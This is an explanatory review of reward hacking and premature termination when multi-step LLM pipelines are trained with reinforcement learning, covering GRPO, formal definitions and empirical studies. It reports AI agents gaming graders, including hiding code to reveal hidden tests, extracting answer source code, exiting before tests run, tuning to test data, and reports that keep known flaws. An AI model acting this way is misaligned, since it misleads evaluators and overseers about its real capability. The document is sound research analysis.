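# Reward hacking and premature termination when multi-step LLM pipelines are trained by reinforcement learning

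## What is a multi-step LLM pipeline, and how is it trained by reinforcement learning?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In a multi-step LLM pipeline, one or more of these models work through a task in separate steps. For example, one step might draw up a plan, another might write and run code, and another might check the result. Engineers usually lay out these steps by hand, but researchers have also begun to use reinforcement learning to train models to choose the steps themselves. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. However, a model rewarded only for a correct final answer may learn to stop early or to build a pipeline too simple for the task.

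### One word problem in four steps

Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 24 pencils and gives 9 pencils to each of its 31 pupils. How many pencils are left? A pipeline for this problem could begin with a Plan step, which sets out to find the total, find the number given away, and subtract. A Programmer step then writes a few lines of Python and runs them to get 336 − 279 = 57. A Verify step solves the problem again in words, without running code, and compares the results. Finally, a Format step cuts all this text down to "57".

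A *workflow* is a pipeline written as a graph, whose nodes are the steps and whose arrows carry the output of one step to the next. *FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each node an *operator*, which is the type of step, along with its settings and a prompt that tells a model what to do there. The later version of the paper, which has a different title from the February 2026 original, lists twelve operators. Besides the four in the pencil example, these include operators that split a problem into parts, run unit tests on code, or take a majority vote among candidate solutions.

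The model under training is the *orchestrator*, which chooses the operators and decides when the workflow is complete. A separate model, the *executor*, carries out the chosen steps to work out the answer, and it usually stays fixed during training.

In Zhang and colleagues' system, the orchestrator makes one edit per turn. It adds an operator, such as Plan or Programmer, and writes that operator's prompt on the next turn. After each edit, the software that holds the graph returns feedback, such as whether the edit succeeded or why it failed. Four operators take eight turns, and the orchestrator issues a "finish" action on the ninth. This whole sequence is a *rollout*, one complete attempt at a task during training. A rollout ends when the orchestrator finishes or reaches a cap on the number of turns. The orchestrator's instructions suggest the order plan, solve, verify, format, but only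 as an example, and the orchestrator determines how much work to do before finishing, up to the cap.

### Who is being trained?

The literature uses much the same vocabulary for three rather different arrangements.

The simplest pipeline is a single agent, a model that calls tools over many turns and sees each result before it acts again. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer factual questions using a search engine. The model writes its reasoning and, if it lacks a fact, a search query. The surrounding software runs the query and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues until it gives a final answer or reaches its action limit. The same model chooses the steps and does the reasoning, so there is no separate executor. The model's instructions allow any number of searches, including none, before it answers.

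In another arrangement, an orchestrator designs a workflow for other models, as in the pencil example. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to direct larger ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It writes the entire workflow in one response instead of editing a graph turn by turn. The workflow has up to five steps and is written as three lists: the subtasks, the model assigned to each, and the earlier results that each model may see. An overly simple workflow would therefore appear as lists with too few entries, rather than as a "finish" action that comes too soon, as it would in Zhang and colleagues' system.

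The remaining arrangement trains several agents together. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) updates agents with different roles and gives each a mix of a shared reward and an individual one. *Mixture-of-Minds* (2025) is a borderline case because it trains its planning, coding and answering agents one after another, each on the output of those before it. A system can run many agents without belonging to this group. In the workflows of Zhang and colleagues, every node runs as an agent with its own role and prompt, but only the orchestrator learns. Extra turns and extra agents can each improve results, so *MAS-OPD* (2026) includes single-turn and multi-turn baselines with one agent as well as multi-agent baselines.

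### The answer-only reward

All of these systems need a numerical reward for each rollout. An *answer-only reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For the pencil problem, it would be 1 for "57" and 0 for anything else, whether the workflow had four operators or one. Jin and colleagues use this kind of reward, with a program that compares the model's answer and the stored answer as strings.

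*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the broader practice of scoring outputs with an automatic check. For mathematics, the check compares the answer with a known result, and for code, it runs a set of test cases. Much of the method's appeal is that it takes less work than the older reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out that a program that checks answers makes both of these steps unnecessary. Nobody has to grade the intermediate steps of an output either.

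The answer-only reward is also popular partly because it looks harder to cheat. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward as written while doing badly on what it was meant to measure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that learned reward models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and gives this as a reason for using fixed rules on reasoning tasks instead. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that automatic checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones.

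Rewarding the final answer works, at least on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the variant that *DeepSeek-R1* describes as trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its reward also included a component for placing the reasoning between the required tags, but nothing in it rewarded longer or more careful reasoning. The model's responses still grew longer over training, which counts against the claim that rewarding the final answer always leads models to reason less.

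Many designs differ only slightly from the answer-only reward. Nielsen and colleagues give 0 to a response whose lists the software cannot read, 0.5 to a readable workflow with a wrong answer, and 1 if the workflow is readable and the answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues add a reward for the form of the workflow.

An answer-only reward gives little indication of which action helped, and pipelines make this problem worse. A single reply to a mathematics question is scored immediately, but an agent may take dozens of actions before receiving any reward, as *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) notes.

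### From rewards to updates: GRPO

Most of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, to turn rewards into changes in the model. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the model to estimate how much reward to expect from each point in the text. That network is typically about as large as the model itself and is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward comes only at the last one. GRPO omits this network and compares several attempts at the same task instead. For the pencil problem, with a group of four attempts, one round goes as follows.

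1. The model attempts the problem four times. It picks tokens with some randomness, so the attempts differ. (Real groups are larger: *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, *DeepSeek-R1* 16.)
2. The checker scores each rollout. Three end in 57 and one does not, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.
3. Subtract the group mean, 0.75. This leaves 0.25 for each correct rollout and −0.75 for the wrong one.
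4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43. The results are roughly +0.58 and −1.73. This number is the rollout's *advantage*: how much better or worse it did than its group.
5. Raise the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage, and lower the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a negative one.

If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the comparison favours none of them.

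In full, training adjusts the model to maximize

$$
\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\Big)\right]
$$

where

$$
\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})},\qquad \hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.
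$$

Here $q$ is the task, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and $o_i$ is the text of rollout $i$, which has $L_i$ tokens and received reward $r_i$. Its $t$-th token is $o_{i,t}$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$. The current model is $\pi_\theta$, which gives the probabilities of possible next tokens, and $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ is the slightly older copy that produced the rollouts. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and groups of rollouts. $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage from step 4, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

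The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much a token's probability has changed since the rollouts were made. *Clipping* limits how much the objective can gain from that change, so one lucky or unlucky batch can't change the model too much. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the old copy gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the token belongs to a correct rollout, raising its probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.6, where the ratio is 1.2. If the token belongs to a wrong rollout, lowering its probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.4, where the ratio is 0.8.

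The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model from which training started. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as $u-\log u-1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the current model's. This estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, while Nielsen and colleagues left the penalty out. The term therefore can't be relied on to keep a model near its original behaviour.

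The factor $1/L_i$ divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a token in a 2,000-token rollout has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 200-token rollout with the same advantage. This weighting affects how strongly training favours short attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* omits this factor from the objective, and *V1* (2026) instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group.

The algorithm changes little when moving from single replies to pipelines. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* notes that GRPO is the same whether $o_i$ is one reply or a long exchange with an environment. Two adjustments are common. The first is to exclude tokens the model did not write, such as search results or feedback on an edit, from the update and the length count, as both Jin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do. The second applies to pipelines with several agents.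 Rollouts are comparable only if they answer the same prompt, so *Stronger-MAS* groups them separately for each agent and each turn.

In standard GRPO, all tokens in a rollout share one advantage (*One Model, All Roles*, 2026). Suppose one of the three correct pencil rollouts used all four operators and another used only Programmer before finishing. Under an answer-only reward, both get an advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces the second rollout's decision to skip Verify along with everything else in that rollout. A *shortcut* is a way to earn the reward while skipping work the designers wanted done. Zhang and colleagues are concerned about two shortcuts in workflow construction, premature termination and oversimplified graphs.

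One common response is *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for intermediate progress or desired behaviour to guide training towards the real goal. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* does this with rewards for reaching milestones, so an agent can earn some reward before it finishes a machine-learning project.

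## Which shortcuts do trained pipelines take, and which of them are reward hacking?

Premature termination means ending a rollout before doing the work needed for a reliable answer. An oversimplified workflow has too few steps for the task, or steps that are too alike. In the later version of *FlowSteer*, Zhang and colleagues cite both shortcuts as motivation and attribute them to methods that cannot repair errors while building a workflow, for instance because a model writes the whole workflow at once. Their introduction gives no figure for how often either shortcut occurs.

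Researchers have counted similar shortcuts in other kinds of agent, but most of these counts come from finished models. They don't compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show that training caused the behaviour.

### Stopping early

The most detailed count comes from a study of automated research, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study tested eight agents on 100 tasks based on published science in seven fields. Each agent combined a language model with a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and runs its code. For each task, the agent saw what researchers in the field already believed and what remained unexplained, but not the original paper's findings. It then had up to four hours to form a hypothesis, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review it. Thirty of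 the tasks had a numerical target, such as the best published score. Each agent tried each task once, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps.

Another AI agent then read the logs, code and report from each run and looked for 45 kinds of failure. It found clear premature termination in 129 runs (16.1%) and a more doubtful version in another 108. The rate varied widely by model: 6% for Claude Sonnet 5, 7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 23% for Qwen3.7-Max and 44% for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini was the only model in its harness, so the harness may explain part of its high rate. But rates for the six models that shared a harness still ranged from 6% to 23%.

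In the example that Fei and colleagues give, the run lasted four turns and about 65 seconds. Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis and described the evidence that would refute it. Then, with almost all of its four hours left, it announced that it was stopping and was ready for its next instruction. It had run no experiment and left its results file empty, and it scored 0. Its final message suggests that it treated an autonomous task as a conversation in which somebody would reply.

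Another Qwen3.7-Max run ended similarly. It started a forecasting job in the background and asked what the user wanted to look at next, and the harness killed the unfinished job. Fei and colleagues class this run as a failure to interact with the environment, which they found in 12% of runs. The 16.1% therefore does not include every run that ended too soon.

Completing every step doesn't guarantee good work either. On the same task that Qwen3.7-Max abandoned after 65 seconds, Claude Sonnet 5 simulated 400 farmers over 12 seasons and wrote a complete paper. The paper reported a gap between private buyers and cooperatives, but Sonnet 5 had chosen the parameters that produced the gap, as stated in its own review. The paper scored 0.1375 out of 1.

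None of this shows an effect of training, because Fei and colleagues did not train any model for these tasks and gave the agents only written instructions. They also can't rule out that the limits on time and tokens contributed to early stopping. Their count of early stops is less certain than some of their other counts. The judging agent agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs (Cohen's kappa was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they don't report agreement for each kind of failure, and they have less confidence in the group that includes premature termination, because those labels require a judgement about the agent's reasoning.

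### Leaving steps out

For the pencil problem, an oversimplified workflow might be Programmer alone, or Programmer three times in a row with no other kind of check. The shortest possible workflow differs between systems. Zhang and colleagues contrast FlowSteer with Workflow-R1, in which the trained model may answer directly without using an operator. FlowSteer's orchestrator has to place at least one operator because only the executor can answer. When several agents train together, one may do all the work while another sits idle. There is little published data on how often trained orchestrators settle on a single step.

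The research agents left out steps in less obvious ways. Their instructions required each agent to reread its report as a sceptical reviewer and record the weakest point. In one run, GLM-5.2 wrote that it would fill this in later, but never did. In a task on quantum error correction, an agent wrote a program that could search for the best solution, but put the search behind a setting that was off by default, so the program returned a stored answer when the grader ran it.

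A much more common failure, seen in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the work without fixing it. One agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting the energy use of heating and cooling systems, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that over 60% was typical. In its review, the agent called the headline result uninterpretable, but it left the 22.4% figure in the abstract. Counting the steps in this pipeline would not reveal the failure, because the agent did carry out the verification step.

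### Answering without searching

In the available measurements, trained search agents learn to search rather than answer from memory, even though answering from memory would save work and an answer-only reward gives a correct answer the same score with or without a search.

*AdaSearch* (2025) re-tested the released Search-R1 model, which Jin and colleagues trained with an answer-only reward. The model searched on every question, including those it could have answered from memory, and scored 0 on a measure of how well a model chooses between memory and search. A comparison model trained without a search engine scored higher on that measure but answered fewer questions correctly.

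*SAAS* (2026) tracked search behaviour throughout training, which gives better evidence of training's effect than testing only a finished model. The model came to search by default, even when it already knew enough to answer. The share of cases in which it kept searching after it no longer needed to rose throughout training and approached 50%. *SAAS* explains that searching often improves the final answer, while an answer-only reward doesn't show whether a particular search was necessary. Such a reward can therefore lead to too much work as well as too little.

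Some search agents may still learn to search too little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes Pangu DeepDiver, a system that rewards an agent for searching more intensively when a question turns out to be ambiguous. Its designers presumably thought agents would otherwise stop searching too soon, but this doesn't show how often they do.

Fei and colleagues found shallow searching in 54.9% of runs, from 45% for GLM-5.2 to 71% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, though the agents weren't trained on the task. The figure includes runs that couldn't search the web, because the 30 tasks with a numerical target had no internet access. In one case, GLM-5.2 had to estimate the greenhouse gas emissions from producing argan oil. It couldn't find how much energy the pressing takes or get past the paywall on the source paper. It then used figures for rapeseed and coconut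 without trying the standard databases for this kind of calculation. This shortcut received a low score of 0.2625.

In other cases, designers want the model to search less. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes several such methods. IKEA gives higher rewards to correct answers that use fewer searches, and trains on a mix of questions that the model can and can't answer from memory. FrugalRAG trains an explicit stop action, chosen by weighing the benefit of another search against the model's confidence. An agent trained in either way may be behaving as intended when it answers immediately.

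### Passing the tests without solving the task

Coding agents can also end the test run too early. If the grader runs a program together with its tests and counts a normal exit as a pass, the program can exit with a success code before the tests run, and the agent gets credit for passing them. The rollout isn't necessarily short, because the agent may have worked for hours by that point.

In an evaluation published in June, the research organization METR (2026) found related behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says a model is cheating when it does better by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating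 more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness.

This made it hard to tell how capable the model was. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) at which the model succeeds half the time. The result changed enormously with the treatment of cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
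|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is partly why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Like Fei and colleagues, METR tested finished models, so it didn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

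Fei and colleagues found that research agents fitted their work to the grader or used leaked test data in 10.1% of runs. One agent had to classify examples from three datasets and could submit its predictions to a scoring service. It wrote a program that tried different cut-off points, submitted the results and kept whichever scored best on the hidden test data. The log records 128 calls to the service. The underlying models were legitimate, but much of their apparent advantage over previous work came from tuning them to the test data.

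### What counts as reward hacking?

Informal definitions of reward hacking can be broad. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) includes any case where an agent scores highly by exploiting flaws, ambiguities or unintended shortcuts in the reward, in a way that conflicts with the designer's goals. Under this definition, a one-step workflow that gives a correct answer would count as reward hacking if its designers had wanted a second check.

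The formal definitions compare the *true reward* $R$, which measures what the designers want, with the *proxy reward* $\tilde R$, which they use in training. A *policy* $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions, such as an orchestrator's way of building workflows. $J(\pi,R)$ is the policy's average reward under $R$.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

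$$
J(\pi,\tilde R)>J(\pi',\tilde R)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R)<J(\pi',R).
$$

In other words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer two clean rooms. A proxy that pays for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable if the robot can only choose which rooms to clean, because no choice earns more than another under this proxy while being worth less to the owner.

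Suppose a workflow's designers want answers that are correct and checked, but reward every correct answer, checked or not. The figures below are invented.

| Policy | Correct (proxy reward) | Correct and checked (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator before training | 60% | 30% |
| Programmer only | 80% | 0% |
| Plan, Programmer, Verify, Format | 80% | 80% |

The last two policies tie on the proxy, so on their own they don't satisfy the definition. But if the four-step policy gave a blank answer in a random 1% of rollouts, its score would fall to 79.2% on both rewards. The Programmer-only policy would then do better on the proxy and far worse on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

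Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is available, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. If only a finite set of policies is available, other unhackable pairs always exist. But an orchestrator chooses its actions with some randomness, so almost any answer-only reward that differs from the designers' real goal will be hackable. Even if a reward is hackable, a particular pipeline trained on it may not have hacked it.

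Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as the model before training. They want to avoid counting every bad result as hacking. Training a model on the exact opposite of the true reward would give terrible results, but it would be odd to call this hacking, since the reward was never a reasonable proxy. Merely mediocre results aren't necessarily hacking either.

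They handle the first problem by requiring the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\left(\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\right)\left(\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right)\right]=r>0
$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars help control traffic, and the designers want to reduce everyone's commuting time. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. In the invented workflow example, treating each rollout as a single action gives a correlation of about 0.53.

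For the second problem, the base policy serves as the threshold. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the condition, a correlated proxy is hackable if

$$
J(\pi^*_{\tilde R},R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R),
$$

where $\pi^*_{\tilde R}$ is the policy that maximizes the proxy. Optimizing the proxy therefore has to leave the designers worse off than they were at the start. Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback. None of these involved building a workflow.

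Suppose training in the invented example produces a workflow that uses Programmer alone. The proxy reward rises from 60% to 80% while the true reward falls from 30% to 0%, which is reward hacking. But if the designers wanted only correct answers, the proxy is the true reward, and the same workflow is an improvement. Classifying the workflow therefore requires first specifying what the pipeline was for.

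The definition also excludes some cheating that most people would call reward hacking. For example, a coding agent might solve 30% of its tasks before training, then honestly solve 50% and cheat on another 20% afterward. Because the true reward has gone up, the policy as a whole would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. METR judges each attempt separately, so it would flag every attempt that cheated.

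### Four explanations for a shortcut

Similar-looking shortcuts can arise in at least four ways. The agent may exploit the grader, make a lucky guess, be stuck in a poor local optimum, or have found an efficient solution.

Exploiting the grader is the clearest form of reward hacking. The agent gets a high score because of how the grader works, without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The cheating that METR found, an early exit from the tests, and the 128 calls to the scoring service all fit this description. But under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even these cases require a comparison with the base policy, and neither METR nor Fei and colleagues report one.

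A lucky guess can earn full marks even when the grading code has no weakness. Fei and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Sonnet 5 found the source paper's method and noted that it could replicate it, but used its own measure instead. It scored 1 out of 1 because its conclusion happened to point in the right direction. They found success for the wrong reasons in 43.8% of runs, but this category also includes hidden bugs and leaked data, so the figure doesn't measure how often runs succeeded by luck.

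One lucky rollout isn't reward hacking under either formal definition, because both compare averages over many attempts. For example, random guessing on four-option questions is right 25% of the time. If doing the work gives the right answer 70% of the time, working is the better policy under both the proxy and the true reward. Guessing becomes more of a concern when it is right about as often as working. If a pipeline can't do better than 50% on difficult yes-or-no questions, an answer-only reward gives it no incentive to work rather than guess.

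In a *poor local optimum*, small changes to the policy lower the reward, although a very different policy would earn more. Suppose an orchestrator's early instructions for Verify are so bad that the step often overrules correct answers. Workflows with Verify score 60%, and those without it score 70%. Training steers the orchestrator away from Verify before it learns to write better instructions, which would have raised the score to 85%. The orchestrator then earns less of both the proxy and the true reward than it could have, because the training process didn't find the better policy. Skalse and colleagues note that settling on such policies is a well-known problem in reinforcement learning.

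Laidlaw and colleagues' condition refers to the policy that maximizes the proxy, so it doesn't strictly apply to a policy that is stuck. Their experiments, though, compare the true reward of the policy that training produced with that of the base policy. Anyone who does the same with a pipeline should also check that its proxy score went up, because if both rewards fell, the training simply failed.

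A misunderstanding about whether a person would reply seems a more likely explanation for the four-turn research run than any of these. The run scored 0, so stopping gained nothing and can't have been reward hacking. It wasn't evidence of a local optimum either, because nobody had trained the model on the task.

Finally, a short solution may simply be efficient. If Programmer always gets sums like the pencil problem right, it is enough on its own, and removing Verify saves money without reducing accuracy. The same goes for a search agent that answers from memory when its memory is reliable.

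It can still be hard to tell efficiency from exploiting the grader. In one of the research tasks, an agent had to learn how to solve differential equations from example data. The instructions included the exact solution to one equation, $\sin(\pi x)$, so the agent submitted that formula without reading the training data, and its error was close to zero. This would have been an excellent answer if the goal had been to solve the equation, but the judging agent marked the run as invalid because the goal was to learn from data.

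The table gives the most plausible classification for each shortcut. The last column lists what researchers would need to find out to be more confident.

| Shortcut | Most plausible classification | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing early | Varies; the four-turn run was not reward hacking | Whether continuing would have improved the score or the true result |
| One-step workflow | Efficient on easy tasks, uncertain on hard ones | Whether a second check catches errors, and whether the designers wanted one |
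| Answering from memory | Efficient if the memory is reliable, otherwise a guess | Whether searching would have changed the answer |
| Leaving one agent idle | Uncertain | Whether the team does worse than it did before training |
| Ending a program before its tests run | Exploiting the grader | Whether the program passes when the tests do run |

A useful test of the shortcuts that motivated *FlowSteer* would be to add a well-written Verify step to workflows that a trained orchestrator had declared finished, then run them on both the training problems and new ones. If accuracy stayed the same, the short workflows were probably efficient. If it rose only on the new problems, the answer-only reward gave no credit for a step that mattered. If it rose on both, the orchestrator could have earned more reward by including the step, which suggests a poor local optimum. The wording of the step matters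 because a badly written check can overrule correct answers and make a necessary step look useless.

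## Why does rewarding only the final answer favour short and simple pipelines?

An answer-only reward gives a one-step workflow the same score as a ten-step workflow if both reach the right answer, so the reward alone doesn't favour short workflows. Whether training moves towards short workflows depends on how the algorithm weights long and short rollouts, how often long workflows fail, and whether the model keeps generating long ones.

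### Equal pay for unequal work

Suppose an orchestrator attempts the pencil problem four times.

| Rollout | Workflow | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (answers directly) | Right | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | Plan, Programmer, Verify, Format | Right | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | The same four steps, plus a branch that solves the problem another way | Wrong | 0 | −1.73 |
| D | The same as C | Right | 1 | +0.58 |

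Training reinforces answering at once in A just as strongly as planning and verifying in B. This follows from the definition of the advantage.

In this group, the three longer rollouts have an average advantage of −0.19, so the update favours answering directly, but only because the one failure happened to be a long rollout. If a direct attempt had failed instead, the update would have favoured the longer workflows. If long and short workflows are right equally often, these differences cancel out over many groups. The model may still drift towards one of them by chance, but the reward doesn't favour the short one.

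An answer-only reward reinforces verification as long as verification makes right answers more frequent on the training tasks. It does not reinforce a check that rarely changes the answer on those tasks, even if the designers want that check for harder tasks later.

Giving every token in a rollout the same advantage can also penalise correct steps. In C, the plan and the code may have been fine and only the branch at fault, but every token the orchestrator wrote gets −1.73. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that GRPO training often collapsed abruptly when a Qwen3 model practised on WebShop, a simulated online store. It argues that the uniform advantage, along with noisy advantage estimates, over-trained the model on the easier turns. Removing the division by the standard deviation did not prevent the collapse, which makes that division a less likely cause but doesn't confirm the paper's explanation.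 It is also only a guess that answering at once or finishing early would count as an "easy turn" in a workflow.

### Dividing by length

Standard GRPO divides each output's loss by its length, so when two outputs have the same advantage, each token in the shorter one gets more weight. If A has 60 tokens and D has 600, and both have an advantage of 0.58, each token in A is weighted by 0.58/60, or about 0.01, ten times the weight on each token in D.

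The effect is reversed for wrong answers. If C also has 600 tokens, each gets a push of about −0.0029, while each token of a wrong 60-token answer would get −0.029. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives this bias from the GRPO objective, which favours shorter responses when they are correct and longer ones when they are wrong.

Suppose a model starts each rollout by choosing between a direct answer and a full workflow, and each option has a fixed length. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so if direct answers score above the group average, full workflows must score below it. Dividing by length changes the size of each update but not its sign. It can therefore speed up or slow down the shift towards the option with the higher average reward, but can't reverse it.

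Dividing the advantage by the rollout's length affects when the orchestrator learns to finish. Suppose Programmer has already returned 57, and the orchestrator can either finish or add Verify. Both paths lead to the right answer and an advantage of +0.58. If finishing now gives a rollout of 200 tokens and verifying gives one of 400, the push per token is 0.0029 for finishing and 0.0014 for verifying, so training favours finishing. Without the division, the two pushes would be equal. If both paths lead to a wrong answer after a bad start, training favours carrying on, because the penalty is spread over more tokens.

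This follows from simple algebra if we ignore clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. It gives the orchestrator an incentive to stop as soon as the answer is probably right, even if a check would be worthwhile.

However, in the best-known test of this bias, dividing by length made responses longer overall, at least for single replies. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics questions with an answer-only reward, using either standard GRPO or *Dr. GRPO*, a variant that removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. Responses grew longer under both. Under standard GRPO they kept growing even as the reward levelled off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and made wrong responses much shorter on the test questions.

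Other results suggest that much of that growth comes from training on wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct responses alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise predicts that training only on correct samples favours short responses, while training only on incorrect ones favours long responses.

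Whether this applies to a pipeline depends on its code. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. *ProAS* (2026), a paper on multi-turn agents, still divides by rollout length in its GRPO formula, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* leaves the division out.

### Lazy agents

The most direct study of a trained pipeline that collapsed into something simpler involves a similar division, by the number of turns. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined ReMA, in which two agents take turns on mathematics problems. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both use the same model weights with different instructions, and both learn from a reward for the final outcome.

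After training, the reasoning agent often did almost nothing. In one example, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent did the whole calculation itself, but overlooked the second E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent returned a blank, then copied out 2,520 when the meta-thinking agent declared the discussion finished.

Zhang, Li and colleagues measured this *laziness* by blocking the model's attention to one agent's message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. A small change means the message had little influence. In the untrained system, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell towards zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after.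 Instructions that forbade blank or trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

This evidence compares behaviour before and after training, so it ties the change to training, unlike the failure counts from finished research agents. It doesn't by itself show which part of training was responsible.

Zhang, Li and colleagues put much of the blame on the division by turns. They consider two rollouts that share the same beginning and earn the same final reward, one short ($S$) and one long ($L$). Their theorem compares how much one turn contributes to the update in each:

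$$
\frac{\lVert g^{S}\rVert}{\lVert g^{L}\rVert}=\frac{T_L}{T_S}\cdot\frac{1}{\kappa}
$$

Here $g$ is the turn's contribution, $T$ is the number of turns in the rollout, and $\kappa$ is the size of the long rollout's contribution relative to the short one's before the division. If $\kappa$ is 1 and the rollouts have two and six turns, the turn in the short rollout counts three times as much as the turn in the long one. The short rollout contributes more whenever $\kappa$ is less than $T_L/T_S$.

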